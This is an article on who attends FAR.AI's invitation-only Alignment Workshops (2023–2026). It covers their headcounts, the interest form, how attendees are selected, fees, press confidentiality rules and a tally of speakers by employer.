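# Who attends FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops, and how they are invited

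## The workshops and their size, as the organisers report them

The Alignment Workshop is a series of invitation-only meetings on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosts the series. Eight workshops took place in North America, Europe and Asia between February 2023 and July 2026. Attendance ranged from 80 to over 300 people, including researchers from AI companies and universities, government officials and funders. FAR.AI gives a headcount for each meeting but has apparently published no attendee list or breakdown by employer or profession, so an account of who attends has to begin with the organisers' figures.

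FAR.AI started in July 2022. In an end-of-year round-up, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it divided its work into research, a coworking space and "field building", which means drawing more people into AI safety research and includes the workshops. FAR.AI then had about a dozen staff, and an operations team of three ran both the events and the coworking space. The workshop programmes combine longer talks with runs of lightning talks of about ten minutes or less. *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, the event page for FAR.AI's largest meeting, also lists breakout discussions and one-on-one conversations.

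### How the series began

Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, the University of Cambridge and New York University organised the first workshop, in San Francisco on 27–28 February 2023. It was not a FAR.AI project in the way the later ones were. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in *Opening Remarks* (2023) that its purpose was to get "mainstream machine learning researchers exposed to ideas in AI alignment".

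Sutskever thought this necessary because researchers in two fields with related questions had hardly spoken to each other. Early alignment thinkers asked what would happen if an AI system could do science and engineering by itself, without limiting the question to the technology of their day. Machine learning researchers had learned to distrust grand predictions after decades of slow progress. When their models could barely classify tiny images of digits, superintelligence seemed too remote to take seriously. Sutskever argued that this attitude was no longer useful by the late 2010s, and hoped the workshop would help make the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) a mainstream topic in machine learning. The plan was to cover only the basics of what the problems are and why they are hard.

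So the organisers wanted guests who were established in machine learning and might know little about alignment. A strong record in alignment research would have been a clearer reason to invite someone as a speaker than as an audience member.

FAR.AI's part in the San Francisco workshop is unclear and was probably small. Its page for the meeting, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, lists researchers from AI labs and universities as co-organisers and gives no role for FAR.AI. FAR.AI now lists the meeting as the first of the series, but it does not seem to have counted it as its own at the end of 2023. Its round-up for that year said it had organised two workshops, with around 150 participants in total. New Orleans, in December, had about 140 of them, and adding San Francisco's 80 would have brought the total to about 220. The other workshop must therefore have been smaller, and was most likely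 the International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of senior scientists that FAR.AI co-organised.

Individuals at FAR.AI may still have helped. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, seems to have attended the February 2023 workshop. In a talk at the second workshop, *AGI Safety* (2023), Gleave recalled Sutskever's speech and some hesitation at the time about taking AGI seriously. But people at three companies and two universities made at least some of the choices behind the 80 names from February 2023, so those names are poor evidence of how FAR.AI selects attendees.

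FAR.AI hosted the workshops from New Orleans on. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $166,500 to FAR.AI for the New Orleans meeting, or about $1,100 per participant, though the grant may not have covered the whole cost. Gleave named Dan Hendrycks, who heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as one of that meeting's co-organisers, and the programme committees of later workshops also included people from outside FAR.AI.

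### Eight meetings and their headcounts

FAR.AI usually holds its workshops alongside one of the three big machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, when many researchers are in town anyway. The table gives FAR.AI's reported attendance for each workshop.

| Date | Place | Length | Conference nearby | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | Two days | None | 80 |
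| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | Two days | NeurIPS 2023 | 149 |
| 21 July 2024 | Vienna | One day | ICML 2024 | 129 |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | Two days | None | 160 |
| 23 April 2025 | Singapore | One day | ICLR 2025 | Over 150 |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | Two days | NeurIPS 2025 | Over 300 |
| 2–3 March 2026 | London | Two days | None | More than 200 |
| 6 July 2026 | Seoul | One day | ICML 2026 | Nearly 200 |

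FAR.AI calls the Santa Cruz meeting the Bay Area Alignment Workshop. FAR.AI has not held an Alignment Workshop since the one in Seoul, only specialised events such as a September 2026 workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its *Events* page lists the next Alignment Workshop for 24–25 April 2027 in San Francisco.

Attendance grew each time FAR.AI returned to a similar setting, though two or three workshops of each kind are weak evidence of a trend. The two workshops before NeurIPS, both two days long, grew from 149 people to over 300. The two alongside ICML, both one day long, grew from 129 to nearly 200. The three with no conference nearby grew from 80 to 160 to more than 200. The Singapore workshop has no similar one to compare it with. Grouping the workshops this way removes much of the unevenness in the table's last column, where attendance fell from New Orleans to Vienna, barely changed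 between Santa Cruz and Singapore, doubled in San Diego and then dropped by about a third in London.

The pattern is similar by calendar year. The two workshops of 2023 had 229 places in total, and there were 289 places in 2024, more than 450 in 2025 and about 400 in 2026. These roughly 1,400 places went to well under 1,400 people, because some people attend repeatedly. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT for most of this period, spoke at all seven meetings from New Orleans to Seoul.

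The headcounts do not show whether the workshops have become easier to get into, because that also depends on how many people wanted a place, and FAR.AI does not publish how many fill in its interest form. In a hypothetical case where 400 people ask for 150 places one year and 1,200 ask for 300 places two years later, the workshop doubles in size while the share who get in falls from 37.5% to 25%. Interest in AI safety grew a great deal between 2023 and 2026, so a fall in the share who get in is a realistic possibility.

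Attendance also depends on venue and location. The Santa Cruz meeting was at Chaminade, a resort, where the number of seats and beds may have limited attendance. The San Diego meeting took place just before NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, opened in the same city, which is a short flight from the Californian AI companies. A San Francisco researcher who was not already going to the conference would have to travel much further for a one-day meeting in Seoul or Singapore. Any of these factors could change attendance by dozens even if the standard for an invitation stayed the same.

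The figures vary in precision. ChengCheng Tan, who wrote FAR.AI's recaps of the earlier meetings, gives exact counts for New Orleans and Vienna in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024) and *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). Tan's *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) gives 160 for Santa Cruz, which may be exact or rounded. From Singapore on, FAR.AI gives only "over", "more than" or "nearly". It does not explain whether the figures include staff and speakers, or whether they count registrations or people who turned up. At least one figure for New Orleans may come from registrations, since the round-up that gives 140 is dated 1 December 2023, nine days before the workshop opened. The later figure of 149 is close enough that the difference hardly matters.

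One version of FAR.AI's London recap, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), opens with a press release about an unrelated policy conference in Washington in 2025. The "over 150" experts it mentions attended that conference, so that number should be kept out of the table. The London workshop had more than 200 people.

The New Orleans workshop had a keynote, 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks for its 149 participants, so roughly one person in four had a slot on the programme. In San Francisco, with 26 talks for 80 people, the share was closer to a third.

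### The larger gatherings around the workshops

Some events that FAR.AI held alongside a workshop drew more people than the workshop itself. Tan reports over 500 guests at an evening social in New Orleans, more than three times the number of workshop participants, so at least 350 of those guests had not attended the workshop. In Vienna, according to Tan, around 250 researchers came to an "Open Social" after the talks. Nearly 100 attended an informal "unconference" the next day, with 18 lightning talks and five discussion sessions.

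These numbers are not workshop attendance, and the three Vienna figures cannot be added together, since many people presumably went to more than one of the events. They matter to anyone who wants to meet workshop participants but has no invitation. In those two cities, two to three times as many people could talk to participants over a drink as heard the talks. FAR.AI's recaps of the later workshops give no comparable figures.

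### How FAR.AI describes its audience

The organisers' descriptions of their guests have changed along with the attendance numbers. FAR.AI describes the San Francisco audience as 80 of the world's leading machine learning researchers, and its page *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* refers to "top ML researchers from industry and academia". Tan described the Santa Cruz guests as researchers and leaders from academia, industry, government and nonprofits. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes the guests as "researchers, policymakers, and industry experts". *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists people from frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models), academia, government and safety organisations.

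Changes in how the workshops are described are weak evidence that a technical meeting gradually began to include policy people, though some of that may be true. FAR.AI's round-up described the people at the second workshop, in New Orleans, as 140 "ML researchers". Two months later Tan described the same meeting as a mixture of people from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and "various government agencies". By Tan's account, then, government staff attended a workshop more than two years before FAR.AI put "policymakers" in its description of London.

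The organisers' terms for attendees also don't change steadily in one direction. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), FAR.AI wrote of "over 300 researchers", which sounds narrower than the description of Santa Cruz a year earlier. But the San Diego programme included a conversation with a former White House adviser on AI and a panel of people who fund alignment research, so "researchers" evidently meant everyone who attended. The London recap uses two terms for the same group, "practitioners" in its summary and "industry experts" in the main text.

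FAR.AI had its own reasons to change how it describes the workshops. In 2025 it began to run conferences that bring policymakers together with technical experts, and its list of *Past Events* now describes the Alignment Workshop as a meeting of "researchers, policymakers, and industry leaders". An organisation that works with governments will tend to mention the officials in its audience, however many there are. The wording is decent evidence of whom FAR.AI wants to attract, but showing that the mix of attendees had shifted would require counts of officials, company staff and academics at each meeting, which FAR.AI could probably produce. One newcomer recounts in *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) that the organisers in London used an app that listed every attendee, so a full list existed, at least for the people who were there.

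## How people get an invitation

Anyone can ask for a place at an Alignment Workshop by filling in an online form. When the organisers of the San Francisco workshop put its talks online in 2023, they included a form for machine learning researchers who wanted to attend a follow-up. By February 2024 that restriction had gone. Tan ended the New Orleans recap by directing anyone who wanted to attend a future workshop to a "short form", and *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* and *London Alignment Workshop 2026* end with similar invitations. FAR.AI's overview page, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, directs prospective speakers and attendees to the same form. In November 2026, *Events* still listed the form as the way to ask for a place.

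### The interest form

FAR.AI now uses a single form, the *Events Expression of Interest Form*, for the Alignment Workshops, its seminar and its specialised workshops. Most of the questions have an asterisk, which normally means they are required.

| Subject | What FAR.AI asks for | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Name and email address | Yes |
| Work | Current position and organisation (unaffiliated people can write "Independent") | Yes |
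| Category | The closest category for the person's work, and the type of institution | Yes |
| Events | Which upcoming events the person wants to attend | Yes |
| Public record | Google Scholar link ("highly preferred"); LinkedIn and personal website, if available | No |
| Background | A short summary of past experience and interest in alignment | No |
| Research interests | One to three sentences | No |
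| Goals | The questions the person most wants to make progress on at the events, and any other hopes for them | No |
| Safety research | Whether the person does AI safety research now, and what they most lack to advance it | Yes |
| Needs | What the person is searching for | Yes |
| Personal details | Region and pronouns | No |
| Publicity | How the person heard of the events, and whether they want the newsletter | Yes |
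| Data sharing | Whether FAR.AI may share the profile with "select trusted partners" | Yes |

FAR.AI's events are invite-only. It reviews submissions to its form but tells people not to expect a response. It may get in touch if it believes a person's "background and interests align well" with an upcoming event. Someone who hears nothing can't tell whether they have been turned down or might still be invited, and gets no feedback that might help them try again. The form has no closing date, so a submission could in principle lead to an invitation many months later, though FAR.AI does not say how long it keeps submissions on file.

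The Google Scholar link is the best clue to what FAR.AI looks for. A Scholar profile lists a person's papers and their citation counts, so a reviewer can quickly judge a publication record. This helps academics and company researchers who publish, but does little for engineers whose work is confidential, or for officials and funders, whose position and organisation probably matter more.

The question about current safety research is harder to interpret. Answering "yes" shows commitment, but the series began as a way to reach people new to alignment, so a professor's "no" could also be a reason to invite them. It would probably help a student with no publications less. The questions about what people lack and what they are searching for seem more useful for FAR.AI's other work, such as grants, or for introducing people to employers and collaborators. The request to share profiles with partner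 organisations "for opportunities of interest" fits that interpretation.

All of this is inferred from the questions. FAR.AI has apparently published no weights for the answers, no quotas for students or company staff, and no procedure for third-party nominations.

### Who makes the choice

FAR.AI's own staff seem to select the attendees. Its job advert for a Senior Programs and Strategy Manager, which closed on 31 October 2025, made the manager responsible for "setting attendee metrics, and running the application and selection processes" for its major conferences and workshops. The manager would report to Lindsay Murachver, the head of programmes, and secondarily to the chief executive. The advert mentions programme committees only as one of the groups, along with speakers, funders and partners, with whom the manager would handle relations. It gives committee members no formal say over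 the guest list, though they may well suggest names.

FAR.AI does not explain what "attendee metrics" are. They could be targets for how many guests come from universities or government, or a looser measure, such as how many are new to the field.

FAR.AI advertised the job again in 2026. The repost on the job board Remotive, *Senior Programs & Strategy Manager @FAR.AI*, describes invitations that start with staff rather than with the form. For each event, staff work out which expertise and perspectives they need, build "target participant lists" and send the first invitations. FAR.AI wanted a manager with an existing network who would propose attendees for their ability to "move a conversation forward", not only for their prominence.

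Some guests ask to come and FAR.AI seeks out others, but it does not publish the proportions. It probably approaches most of the best-known guests directly, since the head of a safety team at a large AI company has little need to fill in a form. About a quarter of the participants in New Orleans had a slot on the programme, and the 2026 advert describes a separate process for inviting speakers.

Because FAR.AI wants the "right mix of attendees", as it puts it in the 2026 advert, it also cannot judge each candidate purely on merit. If 40 good interpretability researchers ask to attend and the organisers want 15, some of the 25 turned down may be stronger than a guest invited as one of the few people working on AI law.

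The job adverts describe what FAR.AI wanted a future employee to do, which is weaker evidence than an account of how it drew up a particular guest list. The first advert closed only a month before the San Diego workshop, so whoever got the job could have had little influence on its guest list. But FAR.AI is unlikely to have listed selecting guests among the manager's duties if outside committees did it.

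### Applying to an invitation-only event

FAR.AI has invited people to apply for events it describes as invitation-only. The clearest case is a specialised workshop that it planned with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local AI safety group, for 28 September 2026. On the event page, *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, FAR.AI describes the meeting as invite-only but adds that "interested participants may apply to attend". It promised to review applications as they arrived.

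FAR.AI, then, uses "invitation-only" to mean that nobody can attend without the organisers' approval. People can ask for an invitation without waiting for the organisers to contact them. An application is such a request, like the interest form, but for one event with a known date.

Rolling review probably helps early applicants, since late ones compete for the remaining places. The Cambridge terms don't necessarily apply to the Alignment Workshops, though, because the Cambridge meeting was for academics at Harvard, MIT and other universities, from professors to PhD students and "advanced early-career scholars". One of its aims was to bring new people into the field, so students may well have found it easier to get into than a workshop that also needs room for company researchers and officials.

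### Fees, grants and travel

People invited to an Alignment Workshop may have to pay to attend. FAR.AI advertised the San Diego workshop with a call to apply and tiered prices from $250 to $1,300. Its event page, *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, gives no prices or admission terms, and it is unclear who paid which price. Conferences commonly charge students least and company employees most, which would fit this price range. If 300 people had all paid, the fees would have totaled between $75,000 and $390,000, but the total could be lower if speakers and some other guests attended free.

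Grants and sponsors have also paid for workshops. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $1,117 per participant for New Orleans. The lowest San Diego price was less than a quarter of that amount, and the highest was more than it. This comparison is rough because the grant per participant is not the cost per participant. Fees or other donors may have added to the budget, and some of the grant may have paid for the evening social. FAR.AI thanks sponsors for financial support in *Singapore Alignment Workshop*.

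FAR.AI mentions no fee waivers or travel support on its pages for San Diego, London or Seoul. It may arrange both privately, as organisers often do for speakers. Some comparable events offer help openly. Irving (2025) promised "some travel support" in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, which announced an invite-only conference in London for October 2025. The institute is a government body, and presumably has less need to recover its costs.

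For many people, the cost of travel will matter more than the price of the ticket. A researcher presenting a paper at NeurIPS has usually found someone to pay for the flight already, so attending an Alignment Workshop in the same city adds the cost of a night or two in a hotel plus any fee. There was no such conference near London, so an independent researcher from another continent could have been invited to a workshop there but been unable to afford the trip.

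### One fellowship's applicants in London

The only detailed first-hand account of getting an invitation comes from Kyung Eun Lim, who wrote *My First AI Safety Workshop*. Lim had worked in physics and on machine learning in industry before coming to AI safety through the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England. There, Lim worked on measuring whether an AI model has really lost dangerous knowledge that its developers tried to remove. The London workshop was Lim's first in the field.

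Lim filled in an expression of interest form, which had questions about experience, goals and the people Lim hoped to meet. The current form has no question about whom applicants hope to meet, so FAR.AI has either changed the form since or used a separate one for London. Lim was surprised at how selective the process was. FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the ERA fellows who applied, and Lim knew of about four who were invited.

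Together the two figures imply about 27 applicants from the fellowship (4 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 26.7). The estimate is rough because Lim may not have known of every invitation. If six fellows were invited, the same 15% would imply 40 applicants. Lim also does not explain where the percentage comes from.

The 15% figure covers only the fellowship's applicants, so it is not a reliable guide to the workshop's overall acceptance rate. Many of those applicants were probably at an early stage in AI safety, and the four fellows who attended made up less than 2% of the more than 200 people in London. Established researchers who filled in the form may have done much better, and guests whom FAR.AI approached directly did not compete in the same way. FAR.AI may also have limited how many people it took from one programme to keep the audience varied, in which case even a very strong group of fellows would have had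 a low success rate.

Lim adds that the fellowship itself accepts fewer than 1% of its applicants. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the chance of getting through both selections in a row is under 0.15%, but people can send FAR.AI the form without having applied for a fellowship.

Lim's account shows that a newcomer could get in, which suggests that FAR.AI doesn't only invite people with a long record in alignment. However, a place on such a competitive fellowship was itself a strong credential.

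### Journalists and confidentiality

FAR.AI also lets in journalists, under rules it set out for London and Seoul in 2026. According to *London Alignment Workshop* and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, everything at the venue and on the event's online platforms is off the record by default. A journalist can report a conversation only if the other person clearly agrees. Speakers in the main hall can put their talks on the record, and the organisers tell the audience which sessions those are.

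The remaining rules make journalists easy to recognise and limit what they can publish:

- They wear press badges throughout, and the organisers mark their profiles on the event platforms.
- They can move freely around the venue, but cannot record or take photographs unless the session is on the record or everyone involved has agreed.
- Nobody may publish a photograph of an attendee without that person's consent. Photographs of speakers giving on-the-record talks are free to share by default.
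- Only registered press and the organisers may conduct interviews for publication or write about the event for news outlets.

FAR.AI can remove people who break the rules or restrict their "future participation", which may be the more serious penalty for someone who hopes to come back.

The Cambridge workshop was off the record for the press and under the Chatham House Rule for everyone else. That rule lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. The London and Seoul rules discourage people from naming other guests, though they do not explicitly forbid it, and may be part of the reason no attendee list has become public. FAR.AI's pages for Singapore and San Diego list no such rules, so the rules may be new in 2026, or FAR.AI may not have published them before.

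### Arguments over a closed list

Lim thought selection made the London workshop friendlier. Everyone there had "passed a certain bar", which created some trust from the start, and senior people were willing to talk to a beginner. This is plausible, but Lim had no other AI safety workshop to compare London with and had just benefited from the selection. Lim also credited the app, which made it easy to arrange three or four private meetings a day, but an open event could use the same app.

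Selection also lets organisers bring together an audience that open registration would not. First come, first served favours people who already follow the field closely enough to see the announcement early. Irving wanted the London conference of October 2025 to bring in experts in areas such as complexity theory, including people who had never worked on AI safety, and few of them would have been watching for a sign-up page. FAR.AI has a similar reason to seek people out if it still wants to reach mainstream machine learning.

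The confidentiality rules are another argument for making the workshops invitation-only. A company researcher may speak more openly about a model's failures when the organisers have approved everyone in the room and can refuse to invite anyone who leaks. How much this matters depends on how much candid talk happens, which the rules make hard for outsiders to find out.

Nobody appears to have published a criticism of FAR.AI's guest lists, but this is poor evidence that everyone is content, because the people best placed to write one may be hoping for an invitation. The organisers of AISUM25, a one-day AI safety event with a planned ticket price of about 50 Australian dollars, chose attendees by application to get a good mix of backgrounds. They acknowledged that "some or even many people" in their community would miss out, called this "genuinely difficult", and asked people not to take it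 as a judgement on any individual. FAR.AI's form has no comparable explanation, and someone who never gets a reply could easily take that as a judgement on their work.

People who aren't invited mainly miss the conversations, since FAR.AI puts many of the talks online. Lim found the conversations more valuable than the talks. Two people independently sent Lim to the same researcher, who then gave detailed criticism of the project, and a chance meeting over coffee led to a possible collaboration. Open events around some workshops partly make up for this, but only for people who are already in the city. The unconference in Vienna, for example, had more lightning talks than the workshop itself, where Tan counts 12.

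Selection by invitation may also reinforce itself. If staff draw on their own networks, they are more likely to think of past attendees and to miss equally good researchers at universities with no links to AI safety. The public form partly remedies this by letting strangers put themselves forward. Being left out matters more than at an ordinary conference, since FAR.AI wrote in its 2025 job advert that its events feed into its grant-making, and in the 2026 one that they "directly shape the global research agenda". Even if the adverts exaggerate, a researcher without an invitation could lose some influence over which problems get attention and money.

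## Who was in the room, judged by the published programmes

Without an attendee list, the best public evidence of who goes to an Alignment Workshop is its list of speakers. FAR.AI names most speakers in its recaps and event pages, usually with an employer. These lists show which kinds of people attended, but not in what proportions. Organisers choose speakers for what they can present, which favours established researchers over students, funders and newcomers. Speakers are also a small share of the people at each workshop. The 34 whom FAR.AI names in its London recap were at most 17% of the more than 200 people there, and the 37 it names for San Diego were about 12% of attendees there.

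The table below groups the speakers at three workshops by their employer at the time. Panellists and people who hosted a conversation count as speakers. Anyone with posts in two groups is counted in a separate row, because many professors also work for AI companies and counting them under either employer would skew the result.

| Employer | San Francisco, February 2023 | San Diego, December 2025 | London, March 2026 |
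|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Other company | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| University or research institute | 8 | 16 | 11 |
| Nonprofit | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Government body | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Funder | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint post | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 37 | 34 |

The San Francisco column is the least certain because the organisers published the speakers' names without their employers. It relies on the jobs those people were publicly known to hold in February 2023, so one or two may be in the wrong row. It has 25 people for 26 talks because Paul Christiano gave two. Researchers at Google Brain count as frontier lab staff, since Google merged that group with DeepMind in April 2023.

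Frontier labs supplied about a quarter of the speakers at each workshop (28% in San Francisco and 24% in both San Diego and London). In San Francisco, five of the six people with joint posts combined a university job with one at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and counting them brings the labs' share to 12 of 25, or nearly half. Some of the apparent fall since then is because FAR.AI's recaps usually list only one employer per person, even for a professor who also works at a company.

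The rise in government speakers, from none to four to six (counting one joint post), is easier to trust and has a simple cause. In February 2023, neither Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), nor the European Union's AI Office existed. Britain set up its institute in November 2023, and the AI Office followed in 2024.

### Google DeepMind's large share in London

*London Alignment Workshop 2026* lists eight speakers from AI labs, all from Google DeepMind. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* lists five speakers from OpenAI, three from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic at the workshop three months earlier. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 34 London speakers had had the same 6-in-37 chance of coming from OpenAI or Anthropic as in San Diego, the probability that none did would be about 1 in 400.

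Location probably explains much of it. Google DeepMind is based in London, while OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and London had no conference like NeurIPS to draw their researchers.

Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London, so neither needed to fly anyone in. UK AISI, which is based in London, had four speakers in San Diego and four in London, counting Christopher Summerfield, who also holds a post at Oxford. The long flight did not keep its staff away, although NeurIPS gave them a second reason to travel.

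The published list may also be incomplete. FAR.AI's event page, *London Alignment Workshop*, features two speakers missing from the recap, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Owain Evans of the nonprofit Truthful AI. With them included, nine of the 36 speakers are from Google DeepMind. The London workshop was off the record by default, so FAR.AI may have left out speakers who did not want publicity, possibly including someone from OpenAI or Anthropic.

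Even a complete list of speakers would not show that OpenAI and Anthropic stayed away from the London workshop, because their staff could have been in the audience. None of the 25 speakers at the San Francisco workshop seems to have worked at DeepMind at the time, although DeepMind researchers helped to organise it.

### Company researchers

Frontier lab staff, often senior, spoke at all eight workshops. FAR.AI's session list for the New Orleans workshop includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Jan Leike of Anthropic gave the keynote in Vienna, and Anca Dragan, who directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, opened the Santa Cruz meeting. The San Diego workshop closed with a panel of four people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

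Judging by the programmes, the mix of labs has varied so much that someone hoping to meet staff from a particular lab might have found none at a given workshop. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) identifies two speakers as OpenAI staff, Noam Brown and Johannes Heidecke. Brown is also the only speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind named in FAR.AI's recap *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. The most recent named speaker from Anthropic is Samuel Bowman, in San Diego.

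Other companies have had few speakers. San Diego had one from Meta, which has trained large models but is not counted among the frontier labs in the table. London had one from the AI company Faculty. Seoul had more variety, with speakers from Alibaba, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the interpretability company Goodfire. The employers FAR.AI lists include no companies that mainly use AI rather than build it, such as banks or hospitals.

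People in this field change jobs often enough to affect a tally. Leike spoke in San Francisco as an OpenAI employee and in Vienna, 17 months later, as an Anthropic employee. Aleksander Madry was an MIT professor at the first workshop and spoke about OpenAI's safety work at the second, ten months later. One version of *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists Adam Kalai, a member of the programme committee, as a research scientist at OpenAI, while another lists Kalai as "CSO" of an organisation called RESI. The table counts Kalai under OpenAI because the December 2025 recap also lists that affiliation.

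Other discrepancies don't change the totals. FAR.AI lists Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon in its London recap and at Oxford on the event page, and Stephen Casper at Harvard in the Seoul recap and at MIT on *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. Both count in the university row either way.

### Academics and students

Universities and research institutes supplied the largest group of speakers in all three programmes. In San Diego they supplied 16 of the 37, or 18 counting the two with joint posts, from institutions including Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech. Their share was lower in London, at 11 of 34, while nonprofits supplied eight. The London academics included people from outside computer science, such as Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and James Black of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

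Students are much harder to identify, because FAR.AI lists speakers' affiliations but not their seniority. Casper was a PhD candidate for much of the series, and some of the other people in the university row were probably students too. Joachim Schaeffer, who spoke in London, was listed under MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with mentors.

The other evidence about early-career attendees is Lim's *My First AI Safety Workshop*, an account of the London workshop. Lim knew of about four invited fellows, who were not necessarily students. The public evidence would therefore look much the same whether students made up 5% or 25% of the London audience.

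Only five of the 34 London speakers had also spoken in San Diego three months before: Gleave, Hadfield, Casper, Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn. At least nine had spoken at some earlier Alignment Workshop, which leaves up to 25 who had not. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) told an audience of over 300 registered attendees that many of them would be there for the first time, but gave no number. The remark is consistent with the turnover among speakers. FAR.AI seems to vary its speakers from one workshop to the next, though first-time speakers may have attended before.

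### Government staff

Tan did not name the government agencies whose staff attended the New Orleans workshop, and none of the 35 people on its session list is recognisable as a government official. The first clear case is from the Vienna workshop in July 2024, where Jelena Luketina and Herbie Bradley gave an update from the UK institute, according to Tan.

UK AISI has been the most regular government participant since then, with staff speaking in Singapore, San Diego, London and Seoul. The London programme also listed two people from the EU AI Office, Matthieu Delescluse and Simon Möller. In Seoul, Lisa Soder of the EU AI Office, Cozmin Ududec of UK AISI and Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute sat on a panel together. Soder took part in a personal capacity, not as an EU representative.

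Most of the people counted here as "government" are technical staff. UK AISI employs many researchers who test AI models, which is closer to the work of a lab's safety team than to that of a minister's office. The EU AI Office staff are closer to policymakers in the usual sense, since their office enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models. Two of the 34 speakers in London were officials in this stricter sense.

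A talk about government policy also doesn't show that an official attended. Tan reports that at the Santa Cruz meeting, Hamza Chaudhry gave updates from Washington and Kwan Yee Ng described Chinese policy, drawing on a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that is not part of the government. Ben Buchanan had been a White House adviser but was at Johns Hopkins University by the time of the San Diego workshop, so the table counts Buchanan as an academic.

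FAR.AI does not seem to have named a serving American official as a speaker at any of the eight workshops. It may meet them elsewhere, since it held its 2025 and 2026 policy conferences in Washington, according to *Past Events*.

### Funders

Ajeya Cotra gave one of the seven main talks in San Francisco while working at Open Philanthropy, which later recommended the grant for the New Orleans workshop. Cotra was also a researcher and spoke about a technical problem in alignment. The talk is good evidence that a funder's employee attended, but not that the organisers invited funders to discuss money.

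The second day of the San Diego workshop included a panel of what FAR.AI calls "the leading funders of AI alignment research". FAR.AI does not name the panellists in its recap or on the event page. James Fox of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety research, probably attended, because FAR.AI quotes Fox's praise for its events on *Events* and puts the San Diego workshop beside Fox's name. It is unknown whether Fox sat on the panel.

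The count of zero therefore misses funders who were in the room in San Diego. The event page's list of 32 sessions omits the funders' panel, the labs' panel and the conversation with Buchanan. FAR.AI may have kept all three off the record. Counting from the session list alone would give six lab speakers instead of nine, although the same page names the other three among its featured speakers. If candid sessions are the least likely to be published, session lists will tend to underrepresent funders, officials and lab staff relative to academics presenting papers.

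Some organisations in other rows also give out money. FAR.AI makes grants, UK AISI funds outside research on alignment, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose Lewis Hammond spoke in London, supports research on cooperative AI. Researchers could therefore have found more potential funders in London than the table suggests.

### Programme committees

FAR.AI has published the names of programme committee members for six workshops. It does not explain what they did, but it presumably trusted their judgement, and most of them probably attended.

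| Workshop | University | Frontier lab | Government or nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 2024 | Brad Knox (UT Austin), Robert Trager (Oxford) | Mary Phuong (Google DeepMind) | Nitarshan Rajkumar (co-founder of UK AISI), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
| Santa Cruz, 2024 | Robert Trager (Oxford), Dawn Song (Berkeley), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) | Anca Dragan (Google DeepMind, also Berkeley) | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
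| Singapore, 2025 | Diyi Yang (Stanford), Ponnurangam Kumaraguru (IIIT Hyderabad), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) | None | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
| San Diego, 2025 | Atoosa Kasirzadeh (Carnegie Mellon) | Adam Kalai (OpenAI), Roger Grosse (Anthropic, also Toronto) | Divya Siddarth (Collective Intelligence Project), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
| London, 2026 | Daniel Kang (Illinois) | Victoria Krakovna (Google DeepMind) | Nicolas Moës (The Future Society), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
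| Seoul, 2026 | Kimin Lee (KAIST), Xudong Pan (Fudan) | None | None |

Leaving out Gleave, academics held 12 of the 20 seats and lab staff held five, though two of the lab staff also had university posts. That roughly matches the speaker lists, where academics also outnumber lab staff. Only one seat went to someone from a government body, and none went to a funder.

However, the committees are not an independent check, because their members often speak at the workshops, as four of the five did in San Diego. Members may also have brought in colleagues. OpenAI had a committee member and five speakers in San Diego, and Google DeepMind had a committee member and eight speakers in London. But location could explain both patterns equally well if FAR.AI picks committee members who live near the venue. Labs can also have speakers without a committee seat, as OpenAI did in Singapore and Seoul.

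### From North America to Asia

All 25 San Francisco speakers worked mainly in the United States or Canada. In San Diego, six of the 37 came from UK AISI, Peking University and the Technion in Israel. San Diego is no easier to reach from abroad than San Francisco, but NeurIPS probably explains part of the difference. London had many speakers from European institutions but none from an Asian one.

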